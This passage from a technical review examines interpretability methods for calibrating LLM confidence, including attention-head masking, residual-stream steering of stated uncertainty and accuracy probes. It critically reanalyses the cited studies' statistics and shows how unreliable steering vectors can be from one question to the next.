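| OpenBookQA | 6.2 ± 1.1 | 5.2 ± 1.9 | 6.9 ± 1.2 | 4.3 ± 1.2 |
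| MedQA-USMLE | 12.0 ± 2.0 | 9.6 ± 1.7 | 17.8 ± 1.9 | 17.2 ± 0.7 |
| SciQ | 3.5 ± 1.1 | 3.3 ± 0.1 | 5.8 ± 1.8 | 5.6 ± 2.0 |

On Mistral, the gains on MMLU, MedMCQA and SciQ ranged from 0.3 to 2.2 points. In most cases, CoCHI kept accuracy about the same or raised it slightly. It did far better than ITI, but ITI's settings in this paper were probably poor.

### Whether CoCHI's gains are real

On MMLU, CoCHI lowered LLaMA's ECE from 5.69 to 4.90, but this improvement of 0.8 points is smaller than the 0.9 by which CoCHI's results varied between runs. Only three of the ten improvements in the table are larger than both spreads listed beside them: LLaMA on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and Gemma on OpenBookQA.

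All ten point the same way, which is better evidence than any one of them alone. But Ren and colleagues chose $k$ to minimise ECE, whereas temperature scaling normally minimises negative log-likelihood. They don't specify which questions they used to choose $k$. If they used the test questions, picking the best of 20 values would lower ECE even if the choice of heads made no difference.

Some of the spreads also look wrong. For example, the paper gives CoCHI's accuracy for Gemma on SciQ as 93.5% ± 10.7. With three runs, a spread that large would require two to be almost perfect and the third to be near 81%, but the unedited model's accuracy varied by only 0.1 points.

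The test sets also seem small, since nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/1,500, which fits three runs of 500 questions each. With 500 answers sorted into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 4, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance. Both 5.7 and 4.9 are close to that, so neither method could have done much better.

Ren and colleagues don't report the overall ECE of the unedited models. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 3.6 ± 2.3 for the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU. Their set-up differed, so the comparison is rough, but the model may have needed no correction.

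This would not be surprising, since Ren and colleagues appear to have used base models, which tend to be better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an ECE of 23.7 on MMLU for the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B, and temperature scaling reduced it to 9.8. CoCHI would have much more overconfidence to remove in instruction-tuned models.

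Ren and colleagues compare CoCHI with the unedited model on two groups of answers, right ones with low confidence and wrong ones with high confidence. CoCHI lowered ECE in both groups on all five datasets. ECE equals the average confidence when every answer is wrong, and one minus the average confidence when every answer is right, so average confidence fell for the wrong answers and rose for the right ones. If the groups come from the unedited model's answers, almost any disturbance would have this effect. Answers selected for extreme confidence tend to move back toward the middle when noise is added, just as the students with the highest marks on one test tend to do a little worse on the next.

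The result also depends on the confidence level that separates the classes. Ren and colleagues tried six levels for LLaMA on MMLU. ECE was 4.9 at 50%, the level they chose, and 5.6 at 20%. At the other four levels it was between 6.4 and 7.1, worse than temperature scaling.

The ablations, in which Ren and colleagues switched off other sets of heads, also used LLaMA on MMLU.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | ECE |
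|---|---|---|
| CoCHI's selection | 61.2% | 4.9 |
| All heads that facilitate confident errors | 20.4% | 47.5 |
| All heads that don't facilitate confident right answers | 23.9% | 15.2 |
| Heads labelled as interfering with confident right answers | 42.7% | 6.9 |
| All candidates from step 3 | 21.9% | 38.5 |
| Random heads | 21.1% | 43.3 |

Without the heads that facilitate confident errors, the model did worse than guessing, so these heads are evidently needed for answering in general, not just for making mistakes. The heads labelled as interfering are no better understood. Ren and colleagues use that label for heads with one gate open and one closed, but Nam and colleagues would call such heads irrelevant. The final mask doesn't depend on the label.

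The random control doesn't test CoCHI's choice of heads. Switching off ten random heads out of 1,024 is very unlikely to reduce accuracy to 21%, so the control probably switched off as many heads as the much larger sets in the table. A proper control would switch off ten random heads and search for the best $k$ in the same way. Without it, the ablations show only that removing many heads badly degrades the model.

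CoCHI took about 70 seconds on a graphics card to find the heads, and the result is a list of ten numbers. The heads can stay off permanently, so the edited model runs no slower. Temperature scaling takes only half a second and uses one number.

PCHI and CoCHI also edit only attention heads, but *Wired for Overconfidence* traced inflated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B almost entirely to feed-forward blocks. Editing heads can affect those blocks only by changing their inputs.

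### Heads that make a model doubt right answers

Masking can also make a model more confident. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) looked for heads that make a model abandon a right answer when someone questions it. They hid a statement in a long text, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question that the statement answered, and then asked whether it was sure, allowing only "yes" or "no". Although its answers were right, the model replied "yes" in only 67.5% of 400 trials.

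They first guessed that retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text, keep the model steady, but masking up to 30 of them had about the same effect as masking random heads. They then identified the heads that attended most strongly to the words "yes" and "no" in cases where the model wrongly answered "no".

| Heads masked | "Yes" after a right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| Top 2 individual heads | 72.3% |
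| Top 5 | 82.5% |
| Top 10 | 78.0% |
| Top 15 | 72.8% |
| Top 20 | 54.0% |

Masking five heads raised the share of "yes" replies by 15 points, but masking 20 lowered it by 13.5. The 400 trials used only five hidden statements, and the share varied between them, so the evidence is weaker than 400 independent trials would provide. Singha Roy and colleagues count every "no" as a switch to a wrong answer, but the model never gave a new answer, so the test measures whether the model admits doubt.

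An edit that only makes "yes" more likely would produce the same gain. To check for this, Singha Roy and colleagues replaced the model's answers with wrong ones and asked again whether it was sure. The model correctly replied "no" every time, with and without the edit. But if "yes" was always very unlikely in this test, the edit could have made it moderately more likely without changing any reply.

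Results on ordinary benchmarks were less favourable. With the heads masked, the model replied "yes" more often after right answers on easy science questions, but less often on MathQA, the hardest of the five datasets. After wrong answers, it replied "yes" slightly more often across the datasets. Masking therefore seems to raise confidence partly regardless of whether the answer is right, which is a risk with any mask applied to all questions.

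Masking a few random heads had little effect in the study. With ten masked, only six of the model's replies were incoherent, which supports the suspicion that Ren and colleagues' random control removed far more than ten heads.

### Making attention depend on uncertainty

UAT-LITE, from Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, changes attention without steering toward any target. It applies to classifiers built on BERT, an older kind of transformer that labels text instead of generating it. The method runs the model ten times while randomly switching off some of its units, and measures how much each token's initial vector varies between runs. It then shrinks the attention scores. If $a_{ij}$ is the score that decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, and $U_i$ is the measured variation of token $i$, the default version uses

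$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda U_i}.$$

The factor is the same for every $j$, so an uncertain token spreads its attention more evenly. The method doesn't give other tokens less weight for being uncertain, although Hossain and colleagues often describe it that way. Their alternative version, based on $U_j$, is closer to that description.

UAT-LITE reduced average ECE over three datasets from 10.7 to 9.6, or by 10%, although the figure in the abstract is about 20%. Averaging ten random runs without changing the attention scores gave a lower ECE of 8.9. Temperature scaling alone reached 3.7, and adding UAT-LITE raised this to 3.8. UAT-LITE also made the model 22.7 times slower. Hossain and colleagues don't present it as a replacement for temperature scaling, and they suggest using it only on difficult inputs.

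### Gated and global edits

PCHI's gate adds information missing from the model's stated confidence, because the probe has learned from labelled examples which activations go with wrong answers. A global mask such as CoCHI's has no such per-question signal. It can still affect right and wrong answers differently, since a head's contribution varies with the text, but only if the heads it removes happen to matter more for errors. Ren and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether this happens.

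The studies don't show how much of the difference comes from gating, because PCHI and CoCHI were tested on different models and questions, and one changes a stated "yes" while the other changes the probabilities of answer options. A direct test would be to apply PCHI's rescaling at full strength to every answer, with coefficients trained for that purpose.

Gating has its own drawbacks. PCHI requires thousands of labelled answers of the right kind and a fixed place in the text where the model states its confidence. CoCHI requires 40 labelled questions, plus whatever it takes to choose $k$, and can run anywhere in the text.

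A gate can also do more harm than good when most answers are right. If PCHI kept the same error rates on easier problems, where 95 of 100 confident answers are right, acting on the last token would correct four of the five errors but cast doubt on ten right answers. With Qwen's rates, it changes more right answers than wrong ones whenever fewer than about 12% of the confident answers are wrong. For the edit to the five earlier tokens, the figure is about 7%. A threshold of 0.5 that works on one set of problems may therefore be far too low on an easier set, and choosing a better one requires new labelled answers.

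## Steering stated confidence in the residual stream

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks both add their output to the residual stream, so adding a vector to the stream can substitute for changing either. This is useful for steering stated confidence, because a head edit such as PCHI's can affect the feed-forward blocks only indirectly. The drawback is that the stream also carries everything else the model computes. In this section, ECE is again in percentage points.

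### How uncertain a model sounds

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbal uncertainty, which is how doubtful an answer sounds, from semantic uncertainty, which is how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A model that never hedges but names a different city each time someone asks for the 29th largest in England has low verbal uncertainty and high semantic uncertainty.

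Ji and colleagues sample ten answers to each question. To measure verbal uncertainty, they have Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score how decisive each answer sounds, from 0 for "I don't know" to 1 for a flat statement. They subtract each score from 1 and average the results. On 50 answers, Llama's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the average ratings of four of the paper's authors.

To measure semantic uncertainty, they group the ten answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

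$$\mathrm{SU} = -\frac{1}{\ln 10}\sum_k q_k \ln q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give 1. If seven agree and the other three all differ, the result is 0.41.

The two measures are only moderately related. Their correlation averaged about 0.3 in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation also depended on the questions. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things.

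To find a steering direction, Ji and colleagues told the models to hedge when unsure, then compared questions that drew heavily hedged answers (verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9) with questions that drew confident ones (at most 0.05). As in ITI, the direction $r$ is the difference between two average activations, here hedged minus confident, scaled to length 1. They compute it in each layer from the residual stream at the last token of the question.

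When a detector flags an answer as probably wrong, the method adds $\alpha r$ to the stream at every token, in roughly the upper half of the layers. The strength is the gap between the two uncertainties:

$$\alpha = \min\bigl(\max(\mathrm{SU} - \mathrm{VU},\ 0),\ \alpha_{\max}\bigr).$$

The method doesn't shift an answer that already sounds as doubtful as it should, and it never makes an answer sound more certain. When asked which third river bounds Manhattan, one model correctly named the Harlem River. With $\alpha = 0.14$ it still named the river but added that it was uncertain, and with $\alpha = 1.4$ it replied that it couldn't verify the name.

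Ji and colleagues can't have used exactly this formula. Both uncertainties lie between 0 and 1, so the gap never exceeds 1, and capping it at a value above 1 would have no effect. Yet they set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4 for Llama-3.1-70B, and raising it from 1 to 5 changed Qwen's results. They probably multiplied the gap by $\alpha_{\max}$. Qwen needs a larger value than the other small models because its activations are longer, so a vector of length 1 moves them relatively less.

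### Fewer confident errors, more refusals

The table shows averages over three sets of short factual questions, before and after the edit.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
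| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% in relative terms. The drop ranged from 21% in the largest model to 38% in Mistral. In Llama-3.1-8B, two thirds of the drop came from wrong answers that became refusals, and the rest from wrong answers that became hedged. In Qwen, most of the drop came from hedging.

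The extra refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose by 8.8 points while right answers fell by 2.1, so about one in four of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. If the model had refused at random, six in ten would have done so.

A control experiment makes the result look weaker. Ji and colleagues replaced the learned direction with random vectors of the same size, still adding them only when the detector fired. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the learned direction. Across the three datasets, random vectors achieved about 43% of the learned direction's reduction. This may be partly because Ji and colleagues count every wrong answer from the unedited model as confident, so any hedge that appears after an edit counts as an improvement.

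The method also takes a lot of compute, since each question needs ten sampled answers and a judge model. Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this by training probes to predict both uncertainties from the question alone. With the probes, Llama-3.1-8B kept most of the improvement on search queries (11.7 of 14.0 points), but only 1.0 of 4.3 points on TriviaQA and 4.0 of 12.1 on PopQA.

Semantic uncertainty measures how consistent a model's answers are, so it can be low for wrong answers and high for right ones. When asked for a third divided by a half, a model treated the question as 3 divided by 0.5 and consistently answered 6. Its semantic uncertainty was zero, so the method would leave the model stating this wrong answer as confidently as before. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, it named the right horse but gave varying details about the jockey and the time. The grouping counted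 these responses as different answers, and after steering the model refused to name a winner.

A single direction also can't show why a model is unsure. *U-Space* (2026) describes separate directions for four kinds of uncertainty. Adding the ambiguity direction during a model's reasoning lowered the model's confidence in the part of the text where the researchers applied it.

### A late correction on multiple-choice questions

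Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, looked for a confidence direction, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the answer options instead of by the model's words. They took the residual stream after each layer and converted it directly into probabilities for A, B, C and D, skipping the remaining layers. In Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance until about layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell through the last layers while the answers hardly changed. Three Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

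Joshi and colleagues call this final stretch a confidence correction phase. It is clearest on questions that test knowledge. On reasoning questions, accuracy keeps rising through the layers, so the correction is harder to separate from the gain in accuracy. The early readings also need some caution, because the output of the middle layers is suited to further processing by later layers, not to direct conversion into probabilities.

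Their steering direction is the average change that the last three layers make to the stream, with each change scaled to length 1:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1} \rVert},$$

where $A_i$ is the stream after layer $i$. Computing it requires no labelled answers. Adding a small multiple $\eta\,\hat c$ to the stream lowered Phi-2's ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed on MMLU's humanities questions also worked on its other subjects and on TruthfulQA, but the result did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2.

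There is a simple way in which a constant vector could do this. Before a model computes its output probabilities, it rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has length $L$ and the added vector has length $\eta$ and lies at right angles to it. Rescaling then shrinks everything that was there before by a factor of

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2+\eta^2}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.75L$, the factor is 0.8. If the added vector favours none of the options, the differences between their scores shrink by a fifth, as they would under temperature scaling with $\beta = 0.8$. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work on last-layer neurons that seem to regulate confidence in this way. Their direction isn't confined to the part of the stream that the output ignores, so this shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. The edit would still have to outperform a fitted temperature to be useful.

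### Stated confidence and accuracy as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), who had earlier worked on CORAL, studied stated confidence in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They asked each model to say, without solving the problem, how confident it was that it could solve it. They repeated the question with eleven versions of the prompt, ranging from telling the model to assume it was probably wrong to telling it to trust its reasoning.

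For each question $q$, they averaged the activations $h_{q,k}$ from the prompts $k$ that drew a confidence above 75%, and subtracted the average from those that drew one below 25%. The steering vector is the mean of these differences over all questions that had both:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal Q}\left(\frac{1}{|H_q|}\sum_{k \in H_q} h_{q,k} - \frac{1}{|L_q|}\sum_{k \in L_q} h_{q,k}\right).$$

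$H_q$ and $L_q$ are the sets of high- and low-confidence prompts for question $q$, and $\mathcal Q$ is the set of questions. Both averages are over prompts for the same question, so its topic and difficulty cancel out. Miao and Ungar varied how the prompt is framed, although they write that the design also controls for this. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious, as well as low confidence.

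They add the vector in one layer while the model states its confidence:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\bar n$ is the average length of an activation in that layer. These are large shifts. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the added vector is three quarters as long as the activation itself, whereas Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma 3 27B declined questions with shifts of at most 6%.

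On MATH, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% at $\alpha = -0.75$ and 86% at $\alpha = 0.75$. With a vector built only from MATH, Llama's confidence on MMLU ranged from 4% to 76%, but Qwen's ranged only from 58% to 69%. Vectors from the base models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. However, Llama's unsteered confidence on MMLU is 48.5% in one table and 18.7% in another, so something besides the vector must have differed between the two experiments.

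Miao and Ungar then looked for a direction that tracks accuracy. They had the model answer each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the activation at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the probe's direction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. They trained a second probe to predict stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 in every layer, about the same as for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its explanatory power.

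Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately, but doesn't use it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and calls the problem a readout failure. The evidence supports a weak connection between the two signals, but "orthogonal" is too strong because the result depends on using probe weights as the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages instead, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached 0.26.

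It fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that effortful reasoning inflates confidence. But their prompt tells the model to give the rating before solving the problem, and they read the activations before the model has written anything. Reasoning that hasn't happened yet can't have affected those activations, so the instructions must be what reverses the relationship.

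### Reading accuracy, then steering the number

A single strength can't calibrate every question, so Miao and Ungar choose one for each:

1. At the end of the prompt, the accuracy probe estimates how likely the model is to be right. A rising curve fitted on validation questions corrects this estimate. Call the result $\hat c_q$.
2. On validation questions, measure the average stated confidence $f(\alpha)$ at strengths from −2 to 2.
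3. For the new question, use the strength that gives the desired confidence on average:

$$\alpha_q = f^{-1}(\hat c_q).$$

4. Have the model state its confidence 50 times with this shift, and report the mean.

With the Llama figures for MATH, $\alpha$ would be $0.5$ for a target of 71% and $-0.5$ for a target of 29%. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so steering can't affect its answers. The table gives ECE on MATH. SteerConf, an existing method, combines the confidence ratings from several cautious and confident prompts.

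| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Two-stage steering | Reduction from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as an improvement of 4 to 7 times, although their figures range from 3.4 to 10.6. Their Brier scores fell to between 0.021 and 0.035. These scores look very low because Miao and Ungar compared confidence with the share of right answers over 50 attempts. A Brier score is usually calculated against a single right or wrong answer, which is much harder to predict.

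The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because the method uses labelled questions to correct the probe's estimates, while the stated confidence in the second column is uncorrected. The test covers only one dataset and apparently only base models, which are less overconfident than the instruction-tuned models that people use. In the steering experiments, the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen both started from an average stated confidence of about 88%.

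### Would a probe alone do?

The steering aims to make the model state $\hat c_q$, an estimate the probe has already produced. A program could display $\hat c_q$ without any steering. Miao and Ungar don't report the ECE of the probe's estimate, so their results can't show whether the steered model's stated confidence is better or worse calibrated than that estimate.

There is reason to expect that steering made the probe's estimate worse. The curve $f$ is an average over questions. Suppose the model's unsteered confidence on one question is 15 points above average, and a given shift changes confidence by the same amount on every question. The steered confidence will then also be about 15 points above the target. The final number is therefore the probe's estimate plus the difference between the model's unsteered confidence on that question and its average. Adding this difference helps only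 if it contains information about accuracy that the probe missed, and Miao and Ungar's main finding is that stated confidence contains hardly any. If so, the method uses 50 extra generations to produce a noisier version of the probe's estimate.

Other results also favour using the probe directly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The probe required no extra tokens and had an ECE of 4.4, against 9.3 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time.

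Confidence inside a model affects what it does next, unlike a number displayed beside its answer. Shifting Gemma 3 27B toward low confidence made it decline far more questions. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence also helped predict which questions the model declined, even after they accounted for token-probability confidence. A model working through a long task makes many similar decisions, such as whether to look something up or check a step. An outside program can reject a finished answer when the probe's score is low, but it can't easily make all these smaller decisions.

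This reply supports Ji and colleagues' method better than Miao and Ungar's. Ji and colleagues steer the model while it writes the answer, so the doubt can change the wording or lead to a refusal. Miao and Ungar steer only a separate run in which the model states its confidence as a number, and that number is never passed to the run that solves the problem. When they steered a model that rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same run, accuracy dropped as the shift in confidence grew. Kumaran and colleagues found that steering stated confidence works only at certain tokens, so steering only at those tokens may limit the loss of accuracy. Steering would also have to work better than the simpler method of writing the probe's estimate into the prompt for the model to take into account.

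Any use of the probe depends on its accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a probe before and after a user tried to talk the model out of its answer. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649 because it now tracked the answer the model kept instead of the correct one. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729. Steering stated confidence toward the probe would therefore have helped before the user objected, but probably hurt afterwards.

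*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead fine-tunes reasoning models to state the score a calibrated probe would give. This changes the weights, but users don't have to search for a steering strength, run the probe, or access activations when the model is in use.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training, like probing, raises the question of what the resulting confidence responds to. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They added a linear probe to each model's last layer and trained it together with a small set of extra weights. The training questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions covered other topics.

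Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the difference comes from comparing a stated number with a probe, but the more important result is what the trained confidence measured. Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gave to the right option, and with output consistency:

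$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$ and $M$ is the number of options. This is one minus a scaled entropy like the one that Ji and colleagues use, with answer options in place of groups of answers. If a model gives 95% to one of four options and splits the rest evenly, consistency is 0.82 whether or not the favourite is right. Accuracy is 0.95 if it is right and about 0.02 if it is wrong.

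In Qwen3.5-9B, confidence trained on medical questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on new medical topics. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing, even on questions where the model almost always picked a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medical questions, the models' confidence followed consistency again.

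Training thus taught the models how well they do on familiar kinds of question. On other kinds, it left them with a measure of how firmly they favour one option. For multiple-choice questions, that measure can be calculated from the output probabilities without any training. A probe attached to the middle of the network also tracked consistency, so it wasn't merely copying the output probabilities from the last layer. With this probe, the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

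This could be a problem for two-stage steering. Miao and Ungar tested their pipeline on MATH with an accuracy probe trained for that purpose. They transferred the steering vector between datasets, but not the probe. On unfamiliar questions, the probe might set a high target for the confident errors that steering is supposed to correct.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from its internal state, since a firm false belief can look the same as a firm true one. CORAL's results suggest this is too pessimistic. Its probe raised accuracy on science tests it wasn't trained on, which requires finding questions where the option the model ranks highest is wrong. CORAL reads the activations after the model has processed each option as a possible answer, while Yax and colleagues ask for a prediction before the model answers. A model may have more evidence about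 a mistake after processing the answer.

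## Side effects and unreliable steering

Most of the results so far are averages over many questions, which can improve even when an edit pushes many individual answers the wrong way. Few studies of truthfulness or confidence count how often this happens. Researchers who steer other traits have counted it, mostly for steering that adds fixed vectors to the residual stream.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

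Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed vectors for 40 sets of questions. Most of the sets concern a model's personality or attitudes, and one is TruthfulQA. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question has two options, one that shows the trait ($y_+$) and one that doesn't ($y_-$). As in ITI, the vector is the difference between two average activations. Tan and colleagues measured the gap between the model's output scores for the two options,

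$$m = \text{score}(y_+) - \text{score}(y_-),$$

at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to see how fast $m$ rises. On several datasets the line sloped the wrong way for almost half of the questions, so steering toward the trait made the model less likely to show it.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 such datasets on the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst, yet the average effect was positive.

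A short calculation shows how an average can hide this. If the effects on individual questions follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{share reversed} = \Phi(-\mu/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of one third means that $\mu$ is only $0.43\,s$, so the effect varies between questions by more than twice its average size. To get the share down to 3%, the average has to be almost twice the standard deviation. (The bell curve is a simplification, because on some datasets Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of questions, one of which moved the wrong way.)

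Steering can shift $m$ in the wrong direction on a question without changing the model's answer. If $m$ falls from 2 to 1, the model still prefers the same option, but that option's probability, counting only the two options, drops from 88% to 73%. Confidence measured from token probabilities therefore changes even when accuracy doesn't.

Part of the variation comes from the question format. On some datasets the vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A, and on others when it was option B. They also often worked better when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the training data for this, so better balancing can't fix it, because the model responds more strongly to the vector in one format than in another. Edits that change a stated "yes" or "no", or the probabilities of lettered options, could have the same problem.

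Two properties of the training activations can predict which datasets will steer badly. Braun and colleagues compared the difference between the two activations for each training question with the overall vector. Where these differences mostly pointed the same way as the vector, steering had a larger effect and reversed fewer answers. It also worked better where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirms both predictors. Anyone who has computed a steering vector already has the data for these checks.

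With 5 to 30 training examples, Braun and colleagues' vectors varied widely from one random sample to the next, but with 200 to 500 they were nearly identical. A stable vector can still be unreliable. The main experiment used 250 examples, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the questions.

These checks don't explain why one question responds to steering and a similar one doesn't. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes that this depends partly on where an activation lies in the plane perpendicular to the concept's direction, because the model is sensitive to the steering vector only in some sectors of that plane.

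Steering vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed. Tan and colleagues computed vectors with one prompt and applied them with another that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steering worked well on mostly the same datasets under both prompts, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

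### Methods that fail on other models

Tan and colleagues found that steering worked well on mostly the same datasets in both their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Two models are too few to show that a method works in general, and larger comparisons have been less encouraging. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

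One of these, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 26% to 32% and Pythia-6.9B's from 23% to 26%. None of the other eight models improved, and three got worse. ITI's results are similarly mixed, with gains on the first Llama models and losses on newer ones in Zhan and colleagues' retest.

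The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and researchers add it to the residual stream on a prompt without any. A task vector replaces the whole stream at one layer with an activation from a prompt that has examples. Da Silva and colleagues used eleven simple tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which each method recovered a given fraction of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples.

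| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in about one case in four. The second row also overstates how well they work, because it reports the best results from a search over eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer. With so many settings and only 50 word pairs per test, the best results are partly luck.

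The number of heads needed also varied. In Mistral-7B v0.3, a function vector for naming capitals did little until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Other tasks needed only a few. Instruction-tuned models did better than base models when the vector included more heads. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that clearly explained the differences between models. A setting such as ITI's 48 heads therefore has to be chosen again for each model.

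A poor result may also reflect how researchers applied the method. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, found that steering with sparse-autoencoder features worked less well than simple baselines such as prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select the features and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Choosing different heads likewise made ITI work on Zhan and colleagues' Qwen models.

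### One direction, several effects

Calling a vector a "truth direction" or a "confidence direction" usually assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. If the hypothesis is true, lengthening a vector should strengthen its concept, and adding two vectors should produce both concepts.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) made a vector that steered toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third one. So a vector that reliably produces a behaviour at one strength does not necessarily represent that behaviour, since the same direction may do something else at another strength or in combination with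 another edit.

Hewitt takes these results as evidence that models process directions in a highly nonlinear way. But competition between possible outputs can produce similar effects even if every score is linear. Suppose a model picks whichever of three responses has the highest score, and two vectors add the following amounts:

| Response | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
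| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

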